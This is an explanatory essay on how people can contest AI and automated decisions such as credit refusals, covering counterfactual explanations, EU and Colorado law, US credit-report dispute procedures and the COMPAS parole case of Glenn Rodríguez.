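# What information lets a person successfully contest an AI decision

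## What it takes to get an AI decision reversed

Banks, insurers, welfare agencies, employers and online platforms use AI systems to make decisions about people or to advise the staff who make them. Some of these decisions are wrong, and the people affected can often ask for a review. European data protection law, for instance, gives people a right to contest certain decisions that an organisation makes solely by automated means. But such a right is of little use to people who cannot say what went wrong, and what they can say depends a good deal on what the organisation has told them.

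*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) uses the example of Aisha, who wants a mortgage for her first home. Her bank's automated system refuses her because her debt-to-income ratio (the share of her income that goes on debt payments) is too high, but the ratio on file is wrong. In an illustration with invented figures, Aisha earns 4,000 a month and pays 1,200 a month on her debts, which is 30 percent. The bank's file still includes a paid-off car loan at 900 a month, which raises the ratio to 52.5 percent. The system refuses everyone above 40 percent and scores the rest on how likely they are to repay.

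### Contesting, recourse and justification

Aisha can contest the refusal by arguing that the bank got it wrong and should reverse it. She can also seek recourse by accepting the refusal as correct and changing her circumstances so that a later application succeeds. Being told to bring the ratio below 40 percent is good recourse advice for someone whose ratio really is 52.5 percent, but it is useless to Aisha because hers is already 30 percent.

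Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish recourse from contesting a decision by whether the applicant the bank refused would have repaid the loan. In recourse, she would not have repaid, so both her finances and the decision have to change. In a contest, she would have repaid, so only the decision needs to change.

The vocabulary is not settled. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020), in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*, use "recourse" for both routes and reserve "appeal" for cases where the data is faulty or incomplete, such as a recorded default on a loan that the person repaid on time. They also suggest wording for a notice that covers both routes. It lists the changes to the applicant's profile that would lead to approval, with a contact in case she believes her profile should already reflect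 them and a deadline for making them if not. Such a notice is easy to provide and would probably have helped Aisha, but it is less useful to someone whose problem lies outside the listed items.

Huang and Grote describe recourse as cooperative, since the applicant takes the decision to be sound and wants to know how to do better. A contest is adversarial because the applicant suspects an error and the bank may prefer that she not find it. An error can damage trust in the bank or expose it to liability. Recourse advice has to be about things a person can change, while a contest may depend on things she can't, like her race or age.

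Whether the bank should use the system at all is a separate question, which Huang and Grote call justification. It depends on the system's record across all applicants, and the developers and the bank have to show that the record is good. When Aisha contests her decision, she has to find the fault in that one decision herself. Using a system that is right 95 percent of the time may be defensible even if Aisha is among the 5 percent it gets wrong.

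Other researchers define contestability more broadly. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021), which analyses 65 submissions to an Australian consultation on AI ethics, includes the avenues for a challenge and the process of review. *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) points out that people may want to dispute a system's data sources, its goals or whether the decision should be automated at all. Those are reasonable things to dispute, but winning such a dispute would not necessarily get a person the loan she was refused.

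### Four grounds for a challenge

A ground is the specific fault that a challenge relies on. Freiesleben and colleagues analyse three grounds that concern evidence and acknowledge that ethical grounds also exist.

The simplest ground is that the data was wrong. Besides cases like Aisha's car loan, examples include outdated employment details, duplicate entries in a credit history, and public records that belong to someone else with the same name. The error has to affect the decision. An old phone number in Aisha's file would be a mistake but not a ground, because correcting it would leave the refusal in place. Sometimes the fault lies in how an organisation derives its figures. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2017) reported in *Unemployment Insurance Agency Making Progress in Reviewing Insurance Fraud Determinations* that, partway through a review, it had overturned 6,872 fraud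 findings. In 72 percent of those reversals, it had originally averaged quarterly wage information.

A model can also misjudge a person when its data about them is correct. Suppose the bank had the correct figure for Aisha, 30 percent, all along, and the system still scored her as unlikely to repay. Freiesleben and colleagues note that the bank could have used the same process to train many models that are about equally accurate and differ only in choices such as the random seed. These models can disagree about individuals, which is called predictive multiplicity. If 35 out of 100 of them would approve Aisha and 65 would refuse her, at least 35 are wrong about her, whichever answer is right. Unless the bank has some reason to prefer its own model, there is at least a 35 percent chance that its model is wrong about her.

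They count this among the kinds of evidence that can warrant reversal, which seems too strong. The guaranteed minimum is the smaller of the two groups, so it can never exceed 50 percent. By itself, it shows that a refusal is uncertain, but not that it is more likely wrong than right.

A person can also contest a decision with relevant evidence that nobody considered. Aisha may have paid rent on time for eight years, and paid more than the mortgage instalment, but the bank's form has no field for rent. The refusal may be right on the facts the bank had but wrong once the bank considers her rent. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of a student accused of cheating who produces drafts, handwritten notes and a version history. The decision maker usually has no model that includes the new evidence, so the person has to explain why that evidence should change the decision.

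This ground overlaps with misjudgement. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan, and vegan diets tend to be low in iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder, and his problem is too much iron. Huang and Grote treat this as a model failing to generalise to an individual, but it is equally a case of the model leaving out his diagnosis, which he needs to prove the failure.

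Finally, the rule or its use may be improper even though the data is accurate and the model works as intended. The system may rely on a protected characteristic, or on a stand-in for one, such as a postcode in a segregated city. The bank may have set its cutoff so strictly that it turns away too many people who would repay. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whom employers rejected after personality tests. Behm had to show that his illness explained his score and had little bearing on the work, as well as that a better score would have got him an interview.

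Challenges of this last kind are harder in one respect. Pointing out the dead car loan appeals to the bank's existing aim of lending to people who will repay, but when Aisha attacks the cutoff, she is asking the bank to change its policy, and she may need a law that makes it do so. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) reviewed 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions. Claimants lost all six cases against online platforms, despite full scrutiny of the algorithm, because a US statute known as Section 230 shields platforms from liability.

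### What each disclosure could reveal

Each kind of disclosure is relevant to only some grounds for contesting a decision. The table shows which disclosures could, in principle, match which grounds, with invented examples for Aisha's case.

| Disclosure | What Aisha might learn | Ground it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that AI was used, and how | A system refused her and no employee read the file | Improper use; evidence nobody considered |
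| Input data: the facts about her that the system used | Debt payments of 2,100 a month, and no entry for rent | Wrong data; evidence nobody considered |
| Ranked reasons: the factors that weighed most | Debt-to-income ratio first, length of credit history second | Wrong data, by pointing to what she should check; an improper factor |
| Decision rule: the exact condition behind the outcome | The bank refuses any ratio above 40 percent | Wrong data, once she works out her own ratio; an improper rule |
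| Counterfactual explanation: what would have had to differ | With a ratio below 40 percent, she would have had the loan | Wrong data, if she already meets the condition; an improper factor |
| What-if query: she alters the inputs and sees the new output | With payments of 1,200, the system approves her | Proof that a data error mattered; an improper factor |
| General logic: factors, weights, thresholds, training data, error rates | The model errs unusually often on people with short credit histories | Misjudgement; evidence nobody considered; an improper rule |
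| Results from equally good models | 35 out of 100 would approve her | Misjudgement |

If an entry in Aisha's record is wrong, the most direct way to help her contest the decision is to show her the entry. Huang and Grote make this point against counterfactual explanations. Such an explanation would reveal the dead car loan only if it happened to concern her debts. Their further claim that confirming the record with the applicant guarantees that any error will be found is optimistic, since, as Freiesleben and colleagues note, even details that people entered themselves can contain unnoticed mistakes.

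The record doesn't show whether an error affected the decision. To find out, Aisha needs the decision rule or a what-if query, so Freiesleben and colleagues recommend that organisations both show people their data and let them test alternative inputs. No disclosure will contain her rent history, so the most the bank can do is make it obvious that rent is missing and give her somewhere to send the receipts.

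### Enough to trigger a review, enough to overturn

Huang and Grote distinguish two standards for how much a person contesting an AI decision has to show. Information meets the triggering standard if it shows a serious possibility of error and so is enough to start a review. It meets the overturn standard if it is enough to get the decision reversed. What counts as enough for each standard depends on the law and the practice of the field.

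If Aisha sees the car loan in her file and writes that she paid it off last year, that ought to trigger a review. To get the refusal overturned, she would want a letter from the car lender confirming the date and a new run of the system that approves her with the corrected ratio. The fact that equally good models would have approved her is a decent argument for a second look but, for the reason given above, a weak one for reversal. Similarly, the link between Behm's test score and his rejection is a reason to review the decision, and his past job reports, which indicated that his condition did not affect his performance, help to determine whether it should be reversed.

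Huang and Grote adopt the lower standard in their definition of contestability. They count information as adequate if it gives a person a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked, which for them includes having it corrected, reconsidered or rerun. This seems right for a notice, provided that the reviewer then investigates the decision. The bank holds the file and the model, so it can rerun the application far more easily than Aisha can. If the reviewer expects her to present a complete case, many challenges will fail when notices meet only the lower standard.

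Their account also assumes that the decision is fully automated. If a loan officer sees a score and then decides, Aisha would also need to know how the officer used it, since the officer may have misused a good prediction or corrected for a bad one.

### From wrong decisions to reversed ones

Even good information does nothing until someone acts on it. Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2020), in *Fair and Responsible AI*, observe that people need information to understand a decision, to decide whether to contest it, and to use as grounds. People can drop out at each of these points, and the losses multiply:

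correction rate = share who learn of the decision × share who spot a ground × share who then file × share reversed

The correction rate is the share of all wrong adverse decisions that are reversed. Each term on the right of the formula is a share of the people who got through the previous step. The formula covers only corrections made through a challenge on some ground, so it leaves out errors an organisation finds by itself and reversals won by a bare request to look again.

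In an invented example, a bank wrongly refuses loans to 1,500 people, and 90 percent of them (1,350) learn of the refusal. Half of those find a ground for challenging it (675), a fifth of those file a challenge (135), and the bank reverses 60 percent of the challenged refusals (81). The correction rate is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.6, or 5.4 percent. The bank could truthfully announce that it reverses 60 percent of the challenges it receives from wrongly refused applicants, even though 1,419 of the 1,500 remain without a loan.

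Two other rates are easier to measure than the correction rate and easy to confuse with it. The filing rate is the share of people with an adverse decision who challenge it, and the reversal rate is the share of filed challenges that change the decision. Both rates include people whom the organisation refused correctly, and those who file are not a random sample of those with a good case. To learn the correction rate, somebody has to recheck decisions that nobody challenged. Michigan rechecked 62,784 unemployment fraud findings that nobody had appealed and, according to MIRS News Service, overturned 43,928 of them.

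The idea that most complaints end early predates AI. In *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1980) divided the path to a dispute into naming (seeing that one has suffered an injury), blaming (holding someone responsible) and claiming (asking that party for a remedy). They concluded from earlier research that only a small fraction of injuries become disputes, and that most of the rest drop out in the early stages. They also suspected that reforms that help only at later stages, such as waiving court fees, mainly benefit people who have already got that far.

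In the invented example, the number of refusals corrected depends heavily on which stage improves. If every wrongly refused applicant learned of the decision and nothing else changed, the bank would correct 90 refusals instead of 81. If instead the reviewer never missed a valid challenge, the bank would correct 135. It would correct 162 if the notice let everyone who read it spot a ground, and 405 if everyone who spotted a ground went on to file. Real figures will differ from one setting to another, and a single disclosure could change several of them at once. For example, seeing the car loan in her file might help Aisha notice the error, make her more willing to write to the bank, and show her which letter to enclose.

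## Telling people that AI was used and how its output entered the decision

Aisha would learn from an ordinary refusal letter that she isn't getting the mortgage, but not necessarily that an AI system had scored her. If she assumes a loan officer read her file, she will probably write back about her steady job and her eight years of rent, which might persuade a loan officer. She would have no reason to ask which figures a system had used, so the paid-off car loan would stay on file.

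The fact that the bank used AI doesn't help Aisha much by itself, though, because it doesn't identify a fault. It mainly gives her a reason to ask more questions, and the most useful ones depend on what the bank did with the system's output.

### Three ways to refuse Aisha

Suppose the bank's software refuses everyone above 40 percent and sends the letter automatically. No employee made a judgement about Aisha, so she should challenge the figures that went into the system by asking the bank to remove the car loan and run her application again. If her complaint is that the form had no field for rent, a rerun would produce the same answer, so she should ask for a person to consider the receipts.

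Now suppose the software only sets a default. It marks Aisha's application "refuse", and a loan officer can change that if he writes down a reason, but he leaves it. The ratio is still wrong, so she should still ask for a corrected rerun, but she can also ask what the officer looked at. If her bank statements were in the file and showed no car payments for a year, he could have caught the error. She should also ask the bank to keep the old recommendation off the reviewer's screen, so that the reviewer doesn't start from "refuse" and need a reason to depart from it, as the first officer did.

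The officer may instead have weighed the score alongside Aisha's payslips, a letter from her employer and his notes of their meeting, and refused her because the score was low and her work contract ends in March. Correcting the ratio addresses only the first reason. Aisha needs to know both, and her best evidence may be a new contract. If he would have refused her whatever the score, proving the software wrong won't overturn the refusal.

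These cases differ by degree. Having an officer who can overrule the software but almost never does is hardly different from having no officer, and Aisha can't see the difference from outside. "A member of staff made the final decision" could be true whether the officer accepted the software's recommendation without checking it or considered the whole case carefully. A more informative notice might read: "Our system recommended refusal. A loan officer saw the recommendation and your application form, but not your bank statements. Officers changed 2 percent of such recommendations last year." The 2 percent figure is still ambiguous, because a low override rate could mean that officers accept recommendations without checking them or that the recommendations are usually right.

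### When a score counts as the decision

In Europe, a person's rights can depend on how the AI's output entered the decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. An organisation might hope to avoid this restriction by having a person, or another company, make the final decision.

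The Court of Justice of the European Union considered an arrangement of this kind in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A woman identified as OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to erase some entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions. Hesse's data protection regulator declined to order SCHUFA to do more, and OQ went to court.

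The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself a decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It relied on the German court's finding that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the consumer's score was too low. The score therefore played a determining role, even though a different company sent the refusal.

The court considered who would be able to answer OQ's questions. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring. The bank might have to, but it generally wouldn't have the information. Under the ruling, an agency in SCHUFA's position must give people "meaningful information about the logic involved". It also needs a legal basis for the scoring, such as the person's explicit consent or a national law with suitable safeguards. Those safeguards include at least the right to have a human intervene, to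 give one's own view and to challenge the decision.

A notice should therefore name whoever produced the score. If Aisha's bank buys its scores from an agency but tells her only that it "used automated credit scoring", she will send her questions to the bank, which may be unable to answer them.

The ruling concerned a score that lenders followed almost every time, and the court did not say how often a lender must follow a score for Article 22 to apply. A lender that follows it in 80 percent of cases may or may not be covered. The case also involved two companies, so the court didn't have to decide whether the same logic applies to a bank whose officers almost always follow the bank's own software, though it would seem to. Article 22 probably doesn't apply where an officer really does weigh the score against other evidence. So Aisha's rights depend on how the bank's staff behave in practice,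 which only the bank knows.

The ruling also did not settle whether SCHUFA's data on OQ was wrong. It came more than five years after she complained to the regulator, and by then SCHUFA said it had already erased the disputed score.

### Notice when a person has the final say

Newer laws apply even when the software has a smaller part in the decision. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to their risk, requires organisations to tell people when a high-risk system makes or supports decisions about them (Article 26(11), as summarised by Stanciu, 2025). Under Article 86, a person can also obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision procedure and of the main elements of the decision, according to the European Commission's *Article 86* page. This right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the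 person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

Article 86 covers decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system, even if the process isn't fully automated. This would cover the officer who left the default in place, and probably the one who weighed the score with other factors. Since the right applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it, its main use may well be in cases where a person had the final say and Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't apply.

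The Act lists the high-risk uses in an annex, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces in its current form. The list includes credit scoring, eligibility for public benefits, recruitment and dismissal, and the pricing of life and health insurance. It does not mention content moderation on online platforms or a private health insurer's refusal to pay for a treatment.

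How much an organisation has to explain is unclear. A bank could reply that its system produced a score and an officer took it into account. That loosely describes the system's role, but Aisha still couldn't tell whether the officer had weighed the score or merely accepted it. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the explanation has to go beyond the fact that AI was used. BEUC thinks it should enable people to recognise a violation of their rights and cover the specific data used. Someone contesting a decision would need that, but the phrase "main elements of the decision" is vague enough for a bank to argue that it can explain less.

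In July 2026 the EU adopted an amendment, the AI Omnibus, that postponed much of the Act. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), the duties of organisations that use the kinds of high-risk systems listed in the annex, including the duty to inform people about AI use, now start on 2 December 2027. Some other transparency duties began on 2 August 2026, but they concern things like chatbots and deepfakes. If Aisha applied through the bank's own chatbot, these duties would require the bank to make clear that she was talking to a machine, but not to explain how it used her score.

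The start date for Article 86 is less clear. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) notes that the amendment kept the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026, except for provisions with their own dates. Article 86 has no date of its own, so on a literal reading the right already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk by their listed uses don't apply until December 2027.

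A transitional clause in Article 111 also supports the later date. When a high-risk system was on the market or in use before the high-risk rules begin, the Act applies to its operators only if the system's design changes significantly from then on. This seems to cover any system that refuses someone before December 2027. If this inference from the text is right, Aisha can't rely on Article 86 before then, and afterwards she could use it only against a new or significantly changed system. No court ruling is cited here for that reading. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030. Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* reported that, before the amendment passed, critics objected to its lack of retroactive effect.

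In May 2026, Colorado repealed its 2024 AI law, which was due to take effect on 30 June, and passed a narrower one, SB 26-189. According to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* (2026), the new law focuses on transparency, notice, recordkeeping and human review. It applies when automated tools "materially influence" consequential decisions about consumers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) says it takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act* (2026), the state's attorney general must adopt rules clarifying the disclosure requirements by the same date. Much may depend on how officials and courts interpret "materially influence", since a bank could claim that its officers gave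 almost any score little weight.

The table gives a rough reading of whether each law would help Aisha if she lived in its jurisdiction and it already applied to her bank's system.

| Law | The output decided | The output set a default | The officer weighed the output with other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, after *OQ v Land Hessen* | Yes | Probably, if officers almost always follow it | Probably not |
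| AI Act, Articles 26(11) and 86 | Yes, though the GDPR may already provide the explanation | Yes | Probably |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Yes | Probably | Only if it materially influenced the refusal |

### What the human's role does to people's perceptions

The legal case for this disclosure is that people can't use a right they don't know they have, and can't question the right party if they don't know who or what decided. That seems correct, but it doesn't establish that people who receive such a notice win more often. *Two Means to an End Goal* (Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar assumption, treating explanations as the source of the information people need to contest a decision. It draws on interviews with 14 experts on regulating and designing AI systems, who among other things considered a French welfare fraud algorithm from the viewpoint of a fictional claimant it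 had flagged. The interviews show how experts connect explanations with contesting a decision, but they can't show how a real claimant would fare.

*Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) provides experimental evidence on how people react to the human's role. The researchers first interviewed 21 people who rent out homes to holidaymakers about a system that Amsterdam had planned to use to detect illegal rentals. Nineteen of them judged the decision maker's ability partly by whether a person was involved, and eight thought civil servants could correct the system's mistakes. One said somebody had to check because databases can be outdated and some homes might have an old licence on file. Aisha's car loan involved much the same problem.

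The researchers then gave 223 online participants one of eight versions of a scenario. Either the AI alone decided whether to send the owner a warning letter, or a civil servant evaluated its output and made the decision. The AI either calculated a probability or checked a set of conditions, and its data came either from a public registry or from doorbell and street cameras. Participants rated the decision maker's ability, benevolence and integrity, and the fairness of the process.

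Human involvement had a large effect on participants' ratings. They rated the civil servant working with AI as more able and more benevolent than the AI alone, and the civil servant's involvement accounted for about 32 percent of the variation in ability ratings and 18 percent in benevolence ratings. Average benevolence ratings were negative in both cases, at −0.49 with the civil servant and −1.68 without, on a scale from −3 to 3. In an exploratory analysis, integrity ratings were also higher with the civil servant. People who gave higher ratings for ability and integrity also tended to think the process was fairer.

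Neither the type of model nor the source of the data had a significant effect on perceived integrity on its own. This is a little surprising, because 20 of the 21 interviewees had judged integrity by the type of model and nine by the source of the data. The two may matter in combination, but the evidence for this came from an exploratory analysis and was weak (p = 0.04, when the threshold for the study's main tests was 0.007).

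The human's role may also matter. Yurrita and colleagues cite two earlier studies that found no significant difference in perceived fairness between full automation and a process in which a person only supervised the AI. They suspect their result differed partly because the civil servant in their study made the final decision. If so, a notice should describe what the employee did, since "with human oversight" could mean either supervising the AI or making the final decision.

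This creates a risk for people with a good case. The participants read that the civil servant would use their own judgement, but they could not check whether this was true. A bank whose officers accept every recommendation without review could make the same statement and might earn the same goodwill. People who think the process was fair may then be less likely to challenge the result, though the experiment did not test that.

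The study also measured people's perceptions rather than whether decisions were reversed, so a notice that made people feel better about the process would have scored well even if it left every wrong decision in place. Participants read about somebody else's case and had no decision of their own to contest. Every version of the scenario mentioned AI, so the experiment compared different roles for AI and could not isolate the effect of disclosing its use.

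## Showing people the data that was used about them

Suppose the bank answers Aisha's questions by sending her the figures its system used, and she sees that her debt payments still include the car loan. She now has a ground for a challenge, and it is probably the easiest kind to prove.

### Why a wrong record is easier to prove than a wrong model

Aisha has better evidence about the car loan than the bank does. The bank has an entry that another company supplied, while she has the lender's letter and a year of statements with no car payments. Maneesha Mithal, an official at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), told a Senate subcommittee in 2013 that consumers are often best placed to judge whether their credit reports are accurate. If Aisha argued instead that the model had misjudged her, the bank would have the advantage, because it holds the model and the repayment records of its other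 borrowers.

The bank can also accept Aisha's correction without conceding that its model is bad. Freiesleben and colleagues set this out as a short proof, which assumes that the model decides correctly whenever its data is right. If Aisha proves that the figures on file are wrong, and the model approves her on the correct ones, then the refusal was wrong by the bank's own standards. The assumption is a strong one, but the bank can hardly reject it without casting doubt on a system it uses for everyone. If the bank instead accepted a challenge to the model itself, it might have to reopen thousands of other refusals.

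In 1970, Congress gave Americans a right to dispute errors in their credit files.

### From the refusal letter to a new application

Suppose Aisha lives in the United States and her bank got the car loan entry from a credit bureau such as Equifax, Experian or TransUnion, which collects records of people's debts and sells reports on them to lenders. Because the report contributed to the refusal, the bank has to send Aisha an adverse action notice. *Requirements on users of consumer reports*, a section of the U.S. Code, requires the notice to include any credit score the bank used, the key factors behind that score and the bureau's contact details. The notice must also state her rights to get a free copy of the report and to dispute its contents. The bank must also give her its specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them, according to *What can I do if my credit application was denied*,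 a guide from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a U.S. regulator.

The notice doesn't have to include the report. Aisha must request it from the bureau, and the U.S. Code gives her 60 days to claim the free copy she is entitled to after a refusal. The bureau can't tell her why the bank refused her, and the notice has to state this. Because the bank knows the reasons and the bureau holds the wrong entry, Aisha has to pass information between them.

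She finds the car loan listed as open and writes to the bureau, enclosing the lender's letter. The FTC advises people to write also to the company that supplied the entry, in this case the car lender. The U.S. Code's *Procedure in case of disputed accuracy* requires the bureau to forward the dispute to the lender within five business days, with all the relevant information she sent. The bureau must finish its reinvestigation within 30 days of receiving the dispute, or 45 if she sends more relevant material in that time. It can stop early if it reasonably decides that the dispute is frivolous, for example because she gave it too little to investigate, so it helps to enclose the letter from the start.

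If the bureau finds that the entry is wrong or incomplete, or can't verify it, it must correct or delete the entry. The rule on unverifiable entries is unusually favourable to the person complaining, because Aisha wins if the car lender fails to back up its entry, even if she can't disprove it. How much this helps depends on what the bureau accepts as verification. A common complaint to the CFPB is that bureaus just take the supplier's word.

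The bureau has to send Aisha the results and a revised report within five business days of finishing its investigation. At her request, it must also tell the bank about a deletion if the bank received the old report in the past six months. If the bureau rejects her dispute, she can add a short statement of her side to the file.

Even if she wins, she still has no mortgage, because the dispute procedure requires the bureau to fix the record but doesn't require the bank to reconsider its refusal. She has to persuade the bank to reopen the case or apply again, at whatever interest rate it then offers and perhaps for a different house. She has successfully contested the record, but for the loan she is in much the same position as someone seeking recourse.

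The new application can also fail. With the car loan removed, she passes the bank's debt-to-income rule, but suppose the bank also requires a credit score of at least 660 and hers was 630. Removing the loan might raise her score by 45 points to 675, which gets her the mortgage, or by only 20 points to 650, in which case the bank refuses her again, this time on accurate data. The bank may also have had a second reason for the first refusal, or it may order its next report from a different bureau that still lists the loan.

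### How often disputes change anything

The FTC measured several of these steps in a study it sent to Congress in December 2012. Researchers recruited 1,001 randomly selected consumers, and trained helpers went through their 2,968 credit reports from the three bureaus with them. The researchers encouraged anyone who found a potentially material error to dispute it, then pulled the reports again and obtained new credit scores to see what had changed.

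| Stage | People | Share of all participants | Share of those who disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed their reports | 1,001 | 100% | |
| Found a possible material error and disputed it | 262 | 26% | 100% |
| Got at least one report changed | 206 | 21% | 79% |
| Had a different credit score as a result | 129 | 13% | 49% |
| Moved to a better risk tier | about 50 | 5% | about 20% |

The 79 percent figure is encouraging, but it measures changes to records, and the FTC acknowledged that many corrections had no effect on the score. Most of the effects were also modest. According to the FTC's announcement of the results, about one participant in 20 saw a score change by more than 25 points, and one in 250 by more than 100. A 25-point change could decide the outcome for somebody just below a lender's cutoff, but it wouldn't for most people.

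The study has limits as evidence about contesting decisions. Its participants had expert help, so they probably found more errors and filed more disputes than people would on their own. They were also drawn from consumers in general, and people whom a lender has just refused may well have more harmful errors in their files. The researchers treated any change to a report as confirming the error, although a bureau must also delete accurate entries that it can't verify. They measured the effect of corrections on credit scores, but nobody took a corrected report back to a lender, so the study can't show how many refusals a correction would have reversed.

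In 2015 the FTC followed up with 121 participants who still had an unresolved dispute. By then 37 accepted that the record was right, while 84 still thought that at least some of it was wrong. Half of those 84 planned to give up, and 38 planned to continue. Some of the 84 may have been mistaken, but if many were right, a first rejection ends a good number of valid disputes. The FTC found that deleted entries had reappeared for only two people, about 1 percent of those whose reports had changed.

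### Complaints in 2025 and 2026

The bureaus' success rates on direct disputes aren't public. The latest official figures cover complaints to the CFPB, which forwards them to the companies and records the replies. According to the CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026), people submitted about 5.8 million complaints about credit and other consumer reports in 2025. Of the complaints the CFPB forwarded, companies closed 40 percent with non-monetary relief, such as a correction to the report, and 51 percent with only an explanation.

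Comparing this 40 percent with the FTC's 79 percent doesn't show whether bureaus have become less willing to fix errors. In 88 percent of the complaints sent to companies, people said they had already tried to resolve the problem with the company, so many of the easy cases had presumably been resolved already. Some complaints come from credit repair firms that charge customers to dispute negative entries, including accurate ones. One person can also submit a separate complaint about each bureau.

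The bureaus' individual rates differed widely. ProPublica (2026) analysed the CFPB's data and found that Experian resolved nearly 20 percent of complaints in the consumer's favour in 2024 and less than 1 percent in 2025. TransUnion's rate began to fall in the summer of 2025 and had roughly halved by October. Equifax, which had agreed to reform its dispute process in a January 2025 settlement with the CFPB, showed no similar decline.

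The number of complaints that the three bureaus closed with relief nevertheless rose from 1.3 million in 2024 to 2.1 million in 2025, according to the CFPB. Complaint volumes had grown greatly, and Equifax largely kept up with them. The CFPB also warned that companies had used different definitions of relief, which makes comparisons between the bureaus less certain.

ProPublica connects the falling rates to the Trump administration's cutbacks at the CFPB, while Experian argues that the vast majority of recent complaints are illegitimate. Worse disclosure probably doesn't explain the drop, because people had the same right to see and dispute their reports in both years. How often a complaint succeeds seems to depend heavily on who is complaining and how much pressure the credit bureau is under to investigate.

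ProPublica also reports a case in which strong evidence failed. Rebecca Sheppard, a Colorado accountant, found her ex-husband's $240,000 student loan debt on her credit report, which had lowered her score by roughly 85 points. She disputed the debt twice with the credit bureaus and then complained to the CFPB, but all three bureaus replied that they had verified it as hers. In December 2025 she tried again by certified mail, enclosing a letter in which the loan's account manager confirmed that she wasn't responsible for the debt. TransUnion replied by postcard that it didn't believe the request came from her. She sued the three bureaus the following month.

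More information would probably not have helped her, since it is hard to think of a better document than the account manager's letter. She needed somebody to read what she sent. In 2021, TransUnion had 171 workers responding to disputes over 38 million entries, or about 222,000 per worker. It has since added staff but would not tell ProPublica how many.

Bureaus and consumers often disagree about whether there was an earlier dispute. In the CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025), around 90 percent of people complaining about the three bureaus said they had already tried to fix the problem. Equifax confirmed this in about 37 percent of cases and TransUnion in about 30 percent, while Experian usually reported a slightly higher rate than consumers did. The disagreement matters more in 2026 because the CFPB now warns people that companies may ignore their complaints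 if they haven't first disputed the entry directly. Anyone in Aisha's position therefore has good reason to keep proof that she sent her letter.

### Glenn Rodríguez and question 19

Even when staff acknowledge an error, it can be hard to show that it affected the result. Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York State, had to find his own way to show this. Rebecca Wexler, a lawyer he wrote to for help, told his story in *Code of Silence* (Washington Monthly, 2017).

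In July 2016 a parole board refused to release Rodríguez. One of its concerns was his high score for prison misconduct from COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment program that US courts and prisons use. He had committed no disciplinary infractions in ten years. The score was probably high because his evaluator had ticked "yes" on question 19, which asks whether the person appears to have "notable disciplinary issues".

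Rodríguez could see the mistake, but not whether it had much effect on his score, because Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, treated the weight of each answer as a trade secret. He found out by comparing results with other prisoners. One man's form matched his except for question 19, which made him suspect that this answer was responsible. Then staff reassessed another prisoner, changing only that answer from "yes" to "no", and that prisoner's score dropped from 8 to 1 on a ten-point scale.

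Rodríguez complained to a supervisor. In September the prison's rehabilitation coordinator agreed in writing that the answer should change and that the board shouldn't see the original assessment again, but nobody reran it. Rodríguez filed a formal grievance, which didn't help either. In January 2017 he went back before the board with the same high score, and the board released him anyway.

A shorter account, The New York Times' *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (2017), argues that he could not explain the error's effect or persuade anyone to correct it because the weights were secret. The longer account suggests that this is only partly right. He had a good idea of the effect and had convinced the coordinator, but he never got a new score. Disclosing the weights would have spared him from having to work out the effect himself, and it would have helped prisoners who didn't know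 anyone with a similar form. But it might not have got his assessment rerun, which required someone with a duty to do it before the next hearing. It is impossible to know whether a corrected score would have changed the first refusal.

The Wisconsin judge who sentenced Eric Loomis had seen his high COMPAS risk score. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts that the state's Supreme Court found Loomis could check the accuracy of his own answers and of the public data on his criminal history. The court did not address his inability to see how much they counted toward the score. A person in that position can correct a mistake but can't tell a reviewer why it matters.

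If a system adds up points, a person who knows the weight of the wrong answer can check whether it changed the decision. They subtract the points and compare the new total with the cutoff, as in the example of Aisha's credit score. In many models, though, the effect of one entry depends on the others, so the dependable way to check is to run the model again on the corrected data.

### What a table of data leaves out

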